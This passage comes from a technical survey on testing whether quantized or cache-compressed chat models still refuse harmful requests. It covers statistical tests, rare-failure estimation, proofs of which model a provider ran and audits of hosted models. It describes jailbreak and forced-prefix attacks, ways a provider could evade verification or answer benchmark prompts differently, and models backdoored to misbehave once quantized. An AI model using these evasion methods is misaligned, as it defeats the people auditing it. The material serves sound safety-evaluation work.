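This bound holds for every query and for any quantizer that restores a key for each token. The summaries take 32 bytes per token and head, an eighth the size of a key stored at 16-bit precision. For caches quantized to 1 or 2 bits, the bound is almost always useless. An earlier formula by Wei and colleagues passed 32,256 checks before they found that it was false. In a counterexample with two tokens, total variation was 0.050, but the formula gave a limit of 0.006. The checks did not reveal the error because they compared averages over many queries.

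Wei and colleagues also offer a tighter bound for an 8-bit quantizer that adds random offsets before rounding. The bound holds with a stated probability, but only if the queries don't depend on those offsets. During text generation the queries do depend on them, because the compressed cache influences each token and so every later query. Wei and colleagues found no violation in 1,000 generated replies from Qwen2.5-7B, which puts the violation rate below 0.3% with 95% confidence, but the proof still doesn't cover text generation.

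When the system used its bound to decide where to return to exact data, one 8-bit cache's score on hard long-text tasks rose from 22.8 to 79.7, about the same as without compression. In some of these experiments the bound was above 1, so it could be used to rank the risks but gave no guarantee.

Neither system's bound can be turned into a statement about refusal. That would require tracking each head's error through all later layers to the logits, where worst-case bounds become enormous. The resulting bound would have to be smaller than the most likely token's lead over the next at every step of the reply, and someone would still have to define which replies count as refusals. An experiment by Wei and colleagues shows why checking single heads isn't enough. When they added errors to one of 28 layers at a time, the score never dropped, so the failures they had seen came from errors accumulating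 across layers.

A cache certificate also covers only the difference between a compressed and an uncompressed cache with the same weights. If those weights are already quantized to 4 bits, even a perfect certificate provides no evidence that the quantized model behaves like the original. Whether cache quantization weakens refusal therefore has to be tested directly.

### Proving which model ran

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lets users of a hosted model check that the provider hasn't swapped in a cheaper build. The provider first publishes a cryptographic commitment, a code that fixes the weights, number formats, hidden instructions and sampling rule without revealing them. After each reply, the provider proves that randomly chosen parts of the computation match the commitment.

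An honest server's results still vary slightly with the order in which it adds numbers, so the checks need a tolerance. Song derives one for each type of operation from its number formats and rounding steps. The proof recomputes a sampled operation from the inputs the server recorded, and accepts the server's result if it is within the tolerance. The tolerance can stay small because the recorded inputs already include errors from earlier layers. The method assumes that the server's kernels stay within their stated rounding limits. In measurements on five models, Song found no false rejections among 1.85 million blocks of matrix multiplication and 1.96 million other results.

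The guarantee covers only large deviations. With the default settings, the chance of accepting a reply is at most about one in a trillion if operations that make up at least half of the compute are outside the tolerance, or if at least half of the tokens break the sampling rule. A provider that stays just under half on both counts always passes. Lowering both thresholds to 10% raises the number of sampled checks from 315 to 2,073, and proofs then take about 6.6 times as much compute. The default checks still detect the usual ways of saving money. For example, when Song quantized all the matrix multiplications, 68% of the computation fell outside the tolerance.

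A proof for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small chat model, took 450 seconds on a graphics processor. That run used only 153 checks and a weaker error limit of about one in a million. Song also reports a development run on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B.

FlashProve-Next identifies the model that ran but does not show that it is safe. If the provider commits to a 4-bit build that explains how to make poison, a valid proof confirms that this build produced the explanation. The proof helps with safety by connecting a test of a particular build to the service that customers receive, but even that connection is incomplete, because Song explicitly excludes small changes to the output. If the first ten tokens of a 500-token reply determine whether it is a refusal, a provider could replace all ten and change only 2% of the reply, well below even the 10% threshold.

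## Testing by sampling whether behavior has changed

Since no one can yet prove that a compressed chat model still refuses what its original refused, testers run both models on a sample of prompts and compare the replies. The resulting statistical estimate applies only to prompts like those in the sample. Its precision depends on the number of prompts and on how often the two models' replies are labeled differently.

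### The paired comparison

The tester sends the same prompts to the original and the build with the same settings, and a judge labels every reply. Only the prompts whose label changes affect the comparison. Let b be the number of prompts on which only the build complies, c the number on which only the original complies, and n the total. Then

shift = (b − c) / n and churn = (b + c) / n.

Suppose a tester sends the same 500 harmful requests to the original and modified models. The modified model complies with 30 that the original refused and refuses 12 that the original complied with. The net shift is 3.6 percentage points toward compliance, and the churn is 8.4%.

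McNemar's test (1947) checks whether chance could explain such a shift. If compression had no net effect, each changed label would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance that 42 tosses split at least as unevenly as 30 to 12 is about 0.8%. That is below the usual 5% threshold, so the tester concludes that the compliance rate has changed.

The size of the change is still uncertain. The standard error of the shift is √((churn − shift²) / n), or 1.29 points here. A 90% confidence interval extends 1.645 standard errors on either side of the estimated shift, from 1.5 to 5.7 points.

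The test is much more sensitive if both models get the same prompts and their results are compared prompt by prompt. Suppose the original complied with 100 of the 500 requests and the build with 118. A tester who treated these as two unrelated samples would get a standard error of 2.6 points on a 3.6-point increase and miss the change. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) applied McNemar's test, which uses paired results, to the accuracy of compressed models. With about 20,000 questions, they detected a drop of only 0.3 points in a 70-billion-parameter model.

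### Why "no significant difference" is not equivalence

Suppose that 12 of the 500 prompts change toward compliance and 9 toward refusal. Tosses of a fair coin would split at least this unevenly 66% of the time, so McNemar's test finds no significant difference. But a test on only 50 prompts, with three changes toward compliance and one toward refusal, gives nearly the same probability (63%), and its 90% interval includes a rise in compliance of up to 10.5 points. With fewer than six changed labels, the two-sided McNemar's test can't reach the 5% threshold even if every change goes the same way, so a test with few enough prompts will find no significant difference between almost any two models.

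An equivalence test assumes that the models differ unless the data show otherwise. Before collecting data, the tester sets an equivalence margin, the largest acceptable shift in either direction. The tester can declare the models equivalent within that margin after rejecting, at the 5% level, both a shift toward compliance at least as large as the margin and a shift toward refusal at least that large. In practice, the tester checks that the whole 90% confidence interval for the shift lies inside the margin. This interval leaves a 5% chance of error at each end, but the true shift can't be beyond both ends of the margin at once, so the risk of wrongly declaring equivalence is only 5%.

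| Prompts | Changed to compliance | Changed to refusal | Shift (points) | 90% interval | McNemar p-value | Change detected? | Equivalent within 3 points? | Within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 30 | 12 | 3.6 | 1.5 to 5.7 | 0.008 | Yes | No | No |
| 500 | 12 | 9 | 0.6 | −0.9 to 2.1 | 0.66 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 50 | 3 | 1 | 4.0 | −2.5 to 10.5 | 0.63 | No | No | No |
| 5,000 | 150 | 100 | 1.0 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.002 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

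In the last row, the build has changed, but by less than the margin. This also happens in real tests. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) measured how the agent software around a model affects its safety benchmark scores, and found one effect that was both statistically significant and equivalent to zero within a two-point margin.

Many published results are inconclusive, like the third row. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, reanalyzed public records of compressed models' answers to benchmark questions. Of 309 comparisons of relatively recent builds, 17% showed equivalence within two points, 6% showed a significant difference, and about 78% showed neither. Singh also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original, and found that none was based on a margin set in advance.

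A margin chosen after seeing the data proves little, because a tester can always choose one wide enough to contain the result. In the first example, the tester could see the interval, then set a margin of six points and declare the models equivalent. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports margins calculated from its own data, but calls them exclusion bounds, which rule out large effects without establishing equivalence.

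The right margin depends on how much harm a change could do. *Safety Under Scaffolding* uses two percentage points, described there as the smallest difference likely to affect a deployment decision, while Kaya uses five. When failures are rare, a fixed margin can hide a large relative increase. If compliance with requests for weapons rises from 1% to 4%, it has quadrupled but is still within a five-point margin. For the most dangerous requests, the tester could instead set a limit on the build's own compliance rate.

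### How many prompts a test needs

If the true shift is zero, a build has about an 80% chance of passing an equivalence test when

n = 8.6 × churn / margin²,

with churn and margin written as fractions. The constant is (1.645 + 1.282)², where 1.645 sets the 5% error rate and 1.282 the 80% chance of passing.

| Churn | Prompts for a 5-point margin | 3-point margin | 2-point margin | 1-point margin |
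|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 170 | 480 | 1,070 | 4,280 |
| 10% | 340 | 950 | 2,140 | 8,560 |
| 20% | 690 | 1,900 | 4,280 | 17,130 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of prompts needed. The test also needs more prompts if there is a true shift smaller than the margin. With 10% churn and a three-point margin, a true shift of one point increases the requirement from 950 prompts to about 1,550.

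Singh gives similar tables for accuracy benchmarks, based on how often results changed in the public records. The general-knowledge benchmark MMLU needs almost three times as many questions as the harder GPQA, because compressed models' results changed on 14% of MMLU questions but 5% of GPQA questions. However, Singh's formula uses a constant of 6.2, which gives an unchanged build only a 60% chance of passing. To give it an 80% chance, the question counts in those tables should be about 39% higher.

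Kübler and colleagues suggest saving work by dropping prompts whose label is unlikely to change. They ran the original model ten times with some randomness and found that nearly half of one benchmark's 12,032 questions always got the same result. The remaining questions included 86% of the changes that a 4-bit build caused. Dropping prompts this way makes sense for detecting damage, but it is riskier for showing equivalence because it misses the other 14%. A shift measured on the remaining questions is also a share of a smaller, less stable set, so the tester can't compare it with a margin meant for the full benchmark.

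### Labels that change without compression

Churn, the share of answers that change between right and wrong, is a poor test of harm on its own. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) drew attention to churn with examples such as an 8-bit build of Llama 2 70B. It solved 54.3% of a set of math problems, compared with 54.6% for the original, yet 14.3% of its answers had changed between right and wrong. Across the 1,707 comparisons in Singh's full collection, the median churn was 12.0% and the median change in accuracy was 2.2 points. In one case, 34 of 198 answers went from right to wrong and another 34 went from wrong to right, so the score did not change.

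Some flips occur even without compression. When Kübler and colleagues reran an uncompressed model, or moved it to other software or hardware, 1.3% to 2.8% of its results flipped. They also tested two 8-bit versions of the model that had almost the same churn, 8.7% and 9.0%, but only the second lost accuracy, by 0.8 points. Kübler and colleagues therefore criticize rules that reject a model when its churn exceeds a fixed level such as 5%.

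Most flips come from near-ties. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) studied reward models, which score replies so that training can favor the better ones. It treats compression as adding a random error of typical size σ to the gap between two scores. The chance that this error reverses the order is 16% when the gap equals σ, 2.3% when it is twice σ and 0.1% when it is three times σ. In the experiments, 89% to 100% of the flips occurred where the original gap was less than twice σ. Because these errors go in both directions, many flips cancel out in the overall rate.

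Random sampling of tokens causes more label changes. If a model complies with a certain request 30% of the time, two runs of the model get different labels 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, once for each combination of four temperatures and five random seeds (the numbers that start a program's random choices). A judge labeled each reply as refusing, partly complying or complying. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got more than one label. When only the seed changed, 13% to 24% did at a temperature of 1, and 5% to 12% did under greedy decoding. Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, found flip rates of up to 53% at a temperature of 1, even where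 the average success rate of attacks changed only modestly.

According to *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), Blagojevich and Sunderland subtracted this background noise for two models by counting only the flips beyond those that restarts and changes of batch or software caused. Kaya used an 8-bit build as a similar control, and it changed 3% to 10% of labels without a significant shift.

When the model samples its tokens, the tester can also collect several replies per prompt and compare how often each model complies. This averages out the chance variation between replies, but not the variation from the choice of prompts. Ten replies to each of 500 prompts give less information than one reply to each of 5,000 prompts, and an analysis that treats them as equal will produce a confidence interval that is too narrow.

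### Errors by the judge

A judge's mistakes can shrink a real shift. Suppose that the judge recognizes 80% of compliant replies and mistakes 5% of refusals for compliance. If a model's true compliance rate is r, the measured rate is

0.80 × r + 0.05 × (1 − r).

Each extra percentage point of true compliance adds only 0.75 points to the rate measured from the judge's labels, so a true shift of four points appears as a three-point shift. A tester who wants to rule out a true shift of four points therefore has to use a three-point margin when using those labels.

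If the judge's error rates differ between the two models, the measured compliance rates can differ even when behavior hasn't changed. Suppose both models comply with 20% of requests, and the judge mislabels 5% of each model's refusals as compliant. It recognizes 80% of the original's compliant replies but only 70% of the build's, because the build's are clumsier. The measured rates are then 20% for the original and 18% for the build, so the build wrongly appears safer. Testing more prompts reduces random error but doesn't remove this bias.

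Larsen had two language models judge the same 35,005 replies. They agreed on 89% of the labels, compared with 71% expected by chance. One labeled 1,955 replies as compliant and the other 2,915. Larsen also found 154 requests for which one model had given exactly the same reply in all five greedy runs. For nine of these requests, a judge gave the identical replies different labels. That judge ran at its default temperature of 1, which probably contributed.

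Scoring rules can affect measured results more than compression does. When Singh changed the rule for extracting final answers from an uncompressed model's replies to math problems, the model's measured accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6%, although the replies were the same. The original and compressed models therefore need the same judge, with the same version and instructions. People should also check a sample of the judge's labels without knowing which model wrote each reply, including some where the judge found no change.

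### Many comparisons at once

A tester might examine 20 kinds of harmful request separately. If compression changed nothing, each test would still have up to a 5% chance of reporting a change, so with independent tests the chance of at least one false alarm could reach 64%. Holm's correction keeps that chance to at most 5% by requiring stronger evidence when there are more tests. It compares the smallest of k p-values with 5% / k, the next with 5% / (k − 1) and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. For p-values of 0.008, 0.03 and 0.04, the thresholds are 0.017, 0.025 and 0.05. The procedure stops at the second p-value, so only the first result counts as significant.

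Pooling all the categories avoids the problem but can hide damage to one of them. Kübler and colleagues therefore add a test based on the category with the largest standardized drop, and simulate how large that drop would be by chance. One 8-bit build passed their pooled test (p = 0.21), but the test for the largest drop gave p = 0.014.

Equivalence tests have the opposite problem. If a build has to be equivalent in all 20 categories, the tests need no correction, because a build outside the margin in any category has at most a 5% chance of passing that category's test. But good builds will often fail. An unchanged build with an 80% chance of passing each of 20 independent tests has only about a 1% chance of passing them all.

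A developer who makes many builds and publishes only the one that passed may also be publishing a build that passed by chance. If 20 builds all have a true shift exactly at the margin, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. The developer can guard against this by testing the chosen build again on new prompts.

### Failures too rare to see

Suppose a build fails on a fraction p of prompts. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A test with no failures therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For 500 prompts, this bound is 0.6%. Bounding the rate at one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 prompts with no failures, or about 474,000 with one failure. At that rate, a service that receives a million such requests a day could still fail on ten of them.

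The judge also has to be very accurate. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, 300,000 trials produce about 3,000 false alarms for people to check. If it misses half of the real failures, the bound on the failure rate doubles.

Ordinary tests show little about rare failures. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. Under greedy decoding, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. Over 10,000 sampled replies per request, Llama gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%.

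Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples with importance sampling. They make an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal values that weakens refusal. They then sample replies from this version and weight each harmful reply by

probability under the real model / probability under the unsafe version.

For example, suppose the real model gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 attempts and the unsafe version once in ten. Of 500 replies from the unsafe version, about 50 are harmful, with an average weight of 0.001. The estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000, which is correct. By contrast, 500 replies from the real model would probably include no harmful ones. In the experiments, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling. But even an innocent rewording of a request could change the risk by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate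 for one wording is weak evidence about others.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples from the model itself, without building an unsafe version. The method periodically shifts sampling toward partial replies that seem more likely to end in failure. Parulekar and Liu (2026) warn in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that estimators can be systematically biased for the rarest events or wrongly return zero, which would make a dangerous build look perfectly safe.

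Another approach extrapolates from a small set of prompts to a larger one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure the probability p that each prompt produces the unwanted behavior. They find that −ln p for the riskiest prompt tends to shrink by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts causes a failure once in 10,000 replies (p = 10⁻⁴), and the riskiest of 1,000 prompts once in 1,000 (p = 10⁻³). The exponent has shrunk from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75. It should then fall to 2.25 for 10,000 prompts and 1.69 for 100,000, so the riskiest of 100,000 prompts would cause a failure about once in 49 replies.

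Jones and colleagues fit this trend to the ten riskiest prompts in the test. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. That may be accurate enough to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, but an error of that size could easily hide the fact that a build fails five times as often as its original.

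### Prompts that an attacker chooses

All these bounds assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, and an attacker's prompts don't. Suppose one prompt in a million makes a build explain how to produce a nerve agent. A test on 300,000 random prompts has a 74% chance of finding no failure, and it would then correctly bound the failure rate at one in 100,000. But an attacker who finds such a prompt can use it every time and publish it for others.

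A larger sample doesn't solve this, because the bound covers only the average failure rate over the distribution. The failure rate on a single prompt can be 100% however low the average is. Jones and colleagues also limit their misuse forecasts to attackers who don't adapt to the model, and leave changes in the distribution to later work.

The tester can instead attack the build with the same methods a real attacker would use. A successful attack proves that the build has a weakness, but a failed one shows only that this search found nothing with this amount of effort. Jailbreaks written for the original aren't enough, because compression may have made the build vulnerable to new ones. To compare the two models fairly, the tester gives the attack the same budget against both and lets it adapt to each.

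### Testing a hosted model

For users who can't see which build a provider runs, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, proposed a test that needs only the replies. The tester sends the same prompts many times to the provider and to a trusted copy of the original, then compares the two collections of text. The similarity of two replies to the same prompt is the number of positions at which they have the same token or character, and

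distance = average similarity among the original's replies + average similarity among the provider's replies − 2 × average similarity between the two groups.

Suppose replies are one token long, and the original model answers "I" 90% of the time and "Sorry" 10%, while the provider's model answers "I" 70% of the time and "Sorry" 30%. The three averages are 0.82, 0.58 and 0.66, so the distance is 0.82 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.66 = 0.08. Two models with the same distribution have an expected distance of zero. To check whether chance could explain the result, the test pools all the replies, randomly splits them into two groups many times, and counts how often the distance between the groups is at least as large as the observed one.

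With 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, the test detected changes such as quantization and watermarking with a median probability of 77%. Gao and colleagues also applied it to 31 commercial services running Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 of them differed from the weights Meta had published.

Such a result does not show a loss of safety, because the test responds to any change in the text, including one caused by a different temperature setting. Most of its prompts were Wikipedia passages for the model to continue, and the distance was only moderately related even to accuracy on programming tasks. Passing the test doesn't show that refusal is unchanged, because the test can miss small differences and its prompts are unlikely to elicit refusals. Gao and colleagues point out that replacing text similarity with an automatic check of each answer turns the method into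 a test of accuracy. Using harmful prompts and a judge that detects refusals would make it a test of refusal.

Newer methods detect smaller or partial changes:

- *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) checks whether a provider's replies rank evenly among the original's. It also covers providers that send only some requests to a 4-bit build.
- Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, request a single token and track the average log probabilities that the service reports. This can reveal a single step of further training at a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods, but only if the provider reveals those probabilities.
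- *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for replies that remain unusual for the advertised model at every temperature, which separates a different model from a mere change of settings. An audit takes 200 requests and costs less than $0.16 in fees.

*Ventor-QTest* (2026) adds safeguards against biased analysis. The auditor fixes the prompts, reply categories and number of repetitions before contacting the provider. The auditor also keeps every reply, including those that fit no category.

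*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* warns that providers may recognize benchmark prompts and treat them differently. A dishonest provider could, for example, answer well-known safety prompts with the original model and everything else with a cheaper version. Cryptographic proofs of which model ran would make this harder, but they require the provider's cooperation. Without them, an auditor needs unpublished prompts that resemble ordinary use.

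## How quantization and pruning change refusal

Published tests give conflicting results on whether quantization weakens refusal. In some tests, quantized models comply with more harmful requests than the originals, while in others they behave about the same or refuse more. The results conflict partly because testers differed in what they compressed and how they measured the result. The rest of the conflict appears to reflect real differences between quantized models, since two quantized versions of the same model can refuse at different rates even at the same number of bits per weight.

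### Audits with different answers

Prasad and Pal found that quantization did little damage to refusal. They tested nine models from six families at 16 bits, at 8 bits with GPTQ and at 4 bits with AWQ, each at up to six temperatures. A panel of six judge models labeled about 322,000 replies from 161 configurations. At 4 bits, the attack success rate (the share of harmful requests that get a harmful reply) stayed the same or fell for seven of the nine models. The clearest damage was to SmolLM3-3B, whose rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. Its original version was already the weakest at refusing. Quantization and high temperature didn't systematically worsen each other's effects.

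Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Q-resafe*. They compressed two older models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct, and found that every method they tried weakened safety. Three of the methods train the model further while quantizing it, and in this study that training used only ten example conversations. The table gives the attack success rates when all ten examples were harmless. Before compression, the rates were 0.3% for Llama and 9.2% for Gemma.

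| Method | Llama, 8-bit | Llama, 4-bit | Gemma, 8-bit | Gemma, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQLM | 17.1% | 18.5% | 23.7% | 25.3% |
| LLM-QAT | 15.1% | 16.9% | 18.4% | 20.7% |
| QLoRA | 41.7% | 42.3% | 37.1% | 39.4% |

The 8-bit builds were 9 to 41 points worse than the originals, and going from 8 bits to 4 added at most another 2.3 points. If rounding were the main cause, the number of bits should matter more. The extra training is a likelier explanation, since even slight further training can weaken refusal in an unquantized model. Training on ten examples of harmful requests and harmful answers raised the rates to between 50% and 85%.

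Chen and colleagues also tested AWQ, which involves no further training, and reported a rate of 42.4% for the 4-bit Llama build. They measured this with sampling settings chosen to weaken refusal, under which the original model's rate was already 29.8%. The fair comparison is therefore with 29.8%, a rise of about 13 points, rather than with 0.3%.

The best method also depends on the model. Kharinaev and colleagues asked 1,067 risky questions of Llama 3.1 8B, which had extensive safety training, and Mistral 7B, which they describe as unaligned. A judge model counted the safe replies:

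| Build | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 84.8% |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 89.5% | 83.1% |
| QUIK, 4-bit | 93.3% | 76.4% |
| QUIP#, 4-bit | 84.4% | 79.5% |
| AQLM, 2-bit | 89.0% | 77.9% |
| QUIP#, 2-bit | 84.3% | 70.1% |

QUIK was the safest 4-bit method for Llama and the least safe for Mistral. For Llama, a 2-bit AQLM build was safer than a 4-bit QUIP# build. The audit later grew to 66 quantized variants, and according to Kaya it still found no method that was consistently the safest.

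A drop in safe replies can come partly from gibberish or repetition rather than harmful content. When linguists labeled the replies of the 2-bit QUIP# build of Llama, the share of safe replies was 11.8 percentage points lower than for the original. Unsafe replies accounted for 6.1 points of the difference, and gibberish or repetition for 5.6.

### Two shifts in opposite directions

In November 2026, Kaya tested whether 4-bit quantization changes refusal more than other weight changes of the same size. Kaya compared three small chat models with their quantized builds, prompt by prompt, and set out the main tests before collecting the data for them. In the forced-start setting, Kaya inserted the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to each of 562 harmful requests and let the model continue. In the free-start setting, the model wrote the whole reply to each of 400 jailbreak prompts.

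The 8-bit builds served as a baseline, and 3% to 10% of the judge's labels changed on them. Only 7% to 35% of their replies to the forced-start prompts matched the original model's word for word, but no rate of harmful replies changed by more than 1.2 percentage points.

These were the shifts at 4 bits, in percentage points. A positive number means more compliance.

| Model | Forced start, judge's labels | Forced start, human labels | Free start, judge's labels |
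|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +6.2 | +19.4 | −2.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0 | +0.7 | −10.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | −1.6 | −4.0 | +3.8 |

Only two of these shifts were statistically significant in the main tests. The Qwen2.5-3B build continued a harmful reply more often than its original, and the Llama-3.2-3B build complied with fewer jailbreaks than its original.

Qwen2.5-3B became more compliant according to both the judge and the human labels, but they differ on how much. Kaya labeled all 101 pairs of replies in which the judge had found harm in only one reply. Kaya found harm only in the build's reply in 34 of these pairs and only in the original's in nine, which makes the direction of the change clear. The size of the change is much less certain, because Kaya labeled only 25 of the 393 pairs in which the judge had found no harm. Each of those 25 represents almost 16 prompts, so changing one label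 moves the estimate by 2.8 points. The 95% interval is 6 to 33 points.

The original Llama model complied with 45.0% of the jailbreaks, and its 4-bit build complied with 34.8%. The 4-bit build also refused more of the harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak (15.2%, compared with 9.5% for the original), but it refused ordinary safe requests about as often as the original did. Quantization most likely made the model more wary of the jailbreak style rather than better at recognizing harm.

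An audit with only one of the two settings would have missed one of the shifts. When Kaya forced replies to the free-start jailbreaks to begin with "Sure, here is", Llama's shift almost disappeared (−1.3 points). Small samples also cause disagreement. On the first 200 jailbreaks, which Kaya used to develop the test, the Qwen3-4B build complied 10 points more often than its original. On the 400 new prompts, the difference was 3.8 points and no longer significant after correction for multiple tests.

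### The size of the error or its pattern

Llama may have shifted because any disturbance of that size makes the model more cautious, in which case most 4-bit builds of it should shift the same way. Or the shift may depend on the exact pattern of the rounding error, and another build could shift the other way.

Kaya made four kinds of fake rounding errors and added them to the original 16-bit weights. Suppose the real errors in a group of weights are +0.01, −0.02, −0.02 and +0.02. The mirrored version reverses every sign, giving −0.01, +0.02, +0.02 and −0.02. The shuffled version assigns the same four values to different weights. The Gaussian version replaces the errors with random numbers from a bell curve, scaled to the same overall size. The scaled versions multiply the real errors by one half or by two.

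A simple approximation predicts what each version should do if the pattern matters. Let e_i be the error in weight i, and s_i the amount by which the compliance rate responds to a small change in that weight. Then

shift ≈ Σ s_i e_i.

Reversing every error reverses the shift, and doubling every error doubles it. With random errors, the terms have random signs, so a single version may move the model either way but the average over many versions is about zero. If the size alone mattered, the mirrored and random versions would all shift the model in the same direction as the real error. The results, in percentage points, were:

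| Error added | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit build | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Half the real error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the real error | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| Mirrored | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled (three versions) | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian (three versions) | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Average of the six random versions | +0.4 | −1.1 |

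The pattern of the error explains these results much better than its size does. The shift grew almost in proportion to the real error and changed sign when the error was mirrored, while the shifts from random errors averaged close to zero. The real error also moved each model further than any of the six random errors did.

The evidence is weaker for Llama than for Qwen2.5-3B. The three shuffled versions of Llama's error average −4.8 points, almost half the real shift, so something that shuffling preserves may also contribute. Averaging the real and mirrored results leaves a shift of −3.3 points, about a third of the total, that doesn't depend on the sign of the error. Neither mirrored version differed significantly from the original on its own, and six random versions are too few to show how unusual the real error is.

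One of the random versions made Llama 7.3 points less compliant and another made it 6.5 points more compliant. Chance in the choice of prompts would not easily explain either change. Kaya's results therefore suggest that compressing a model to 4 bits is a little like drawing one of these errors at random. Compression may change refusal by several points, and neither the size of the error nor the number of bits indicates the direction.

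Other quantizers, which produce different errors, gave different results:

| Quantizer | Bits per weight | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default of mlx-lm, a program for Apple computers | 4.5 | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| AWQ | 4.5 | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | 4.5 | Build failed | −5.2 |
| MXFP4, a floating-point format | 4.25 | −0.7 | −16.0 |
| Q4_K_M in llama.cpp | 5.0 | −1.2 | +2.5 |

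AWQ reproduced the shift in Qwen2.5-3B but not the one in Llama. Q4_K_M shifted neither model significantly. Kadadekar (2026) likewise found, in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, that no Q4_K_M build changed refusal by more than three points. But Kaya's Q4_K_M builds still changed 12% to 16% of the judge's labels, and good results on a few models don't guarantee good results on the next.

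The study covers three models with three to four billion parameters, all under greedy decoding. Kaya was the only human annotator, and the main judge was a 4-bit model that undercounted harm. The fake errors covered all the quantized weights at once, so they don't show which layers cause the shifts. The results give one reason why honest audits of the same model can disagree, but they don't establish the typical effect of 4-bit quantization. Kaya also notes that an attacker can build a model that behaves well at full precision and badly once someone quantizes it.

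### Rounding the cache instead of the weights

A server can also weaken refusal without changing the weights. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, kept the weights of eleven models at 16 bits and rounded only the stored keys and values of earlier tokens. They used 1,894 prompts from five benchmarks and mainly measured the share of the original model's refusals that turned into compliance.

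With its cache quantized to 4 bits, Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals on a set of 520 harmful requests, while its perplexity rose by only 3%. An operator who monitored only perplexity would have seen little sign of the lost refusals. On the same test, Llama 3.1 8B lost 0.8% of its refusals and Qwen-2.5-7B lost 90.3%, so a setting that preserves nearly all of one model's refusals can remove most of another's. Gemma-2-9B lost 0.8% with a 3-bit cache and 91.8% with a 2-bit cache.

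Mistral still predicted text well but refused less, while Qwen broke down in general. With a 6-bit cache, Qwen's perplexity was already 1,803 times the original's, and its score for following instructions fell from 69.5% to 16.8%. The measure sorts replies into refusals and compliance, so some of Qwen's lost refusals may be text too incoherent to help anyone cause harm. It also ignores changes from compliance to refusal. With a 2-bit cache, Yi-1.5-9B complied with 54.9% of the unsafe requests it had previously refused. But it also refused 85.2% of safe requests, up from 2.0%, so it could no longer distinguish safe requests from unsafe ones.

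The problem also occurs in ordinary serving software. vLLM can store the cache in two 8-bit floating-point formats. Qwen-2.5-7B lost 30.3% of its refusals with the less precise format and 7.1% with the other. In a simulated 8-bit format with 256 evenly spaced values, it lost only 0.2%. Floating-point formats use some of their bits for the exponent, which leaves fewer for the digits. So knowing that a service uses an "8-bit cache" is not enough to predict how many refusals the model will keep.

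Xu and colleagues trace much of the damage to a few channels (positions in the key and value vectors) with unusually large numbers. Suppose a layer has one channel that runs from −30 to 30 and another from −1 to 1. If both share a 4-bit scale, the available values are 4 apart, wider than the second channel's whole range, so most of any information that channel carries about whether to refuse is lost. Giving small groups of channels their own scales solves this, unless the information lies in the large channels themselves or is spread over many layers.

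They therefore test each layer separately on a few dozen prompts and choose a repair based on the results. The whole procedure takes about 35 minutes on a GPU.

| Model | Cache bits | Refusals lost | Repair | Refusals lost after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4 | 90.3% | First two layers kept at 16 bits | 1.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 4 | 15.2% | A separate scale for every 64 channels | 7.3% |
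| Phi-3.5-mini | 3 | 43.8% | First 15 layers kept at 16 bits | 6.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 91.8% | A separate scale for every 64 channels | 2.7% |

The repairs work well but not completely. Mistral still lost one refusal in 14 after its repair. For Qwen, keeping the first four layers at 16 bits worked less well than keeping only the first two, so an operator can't assume that a more cautious setting is safer.

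### Removing layers

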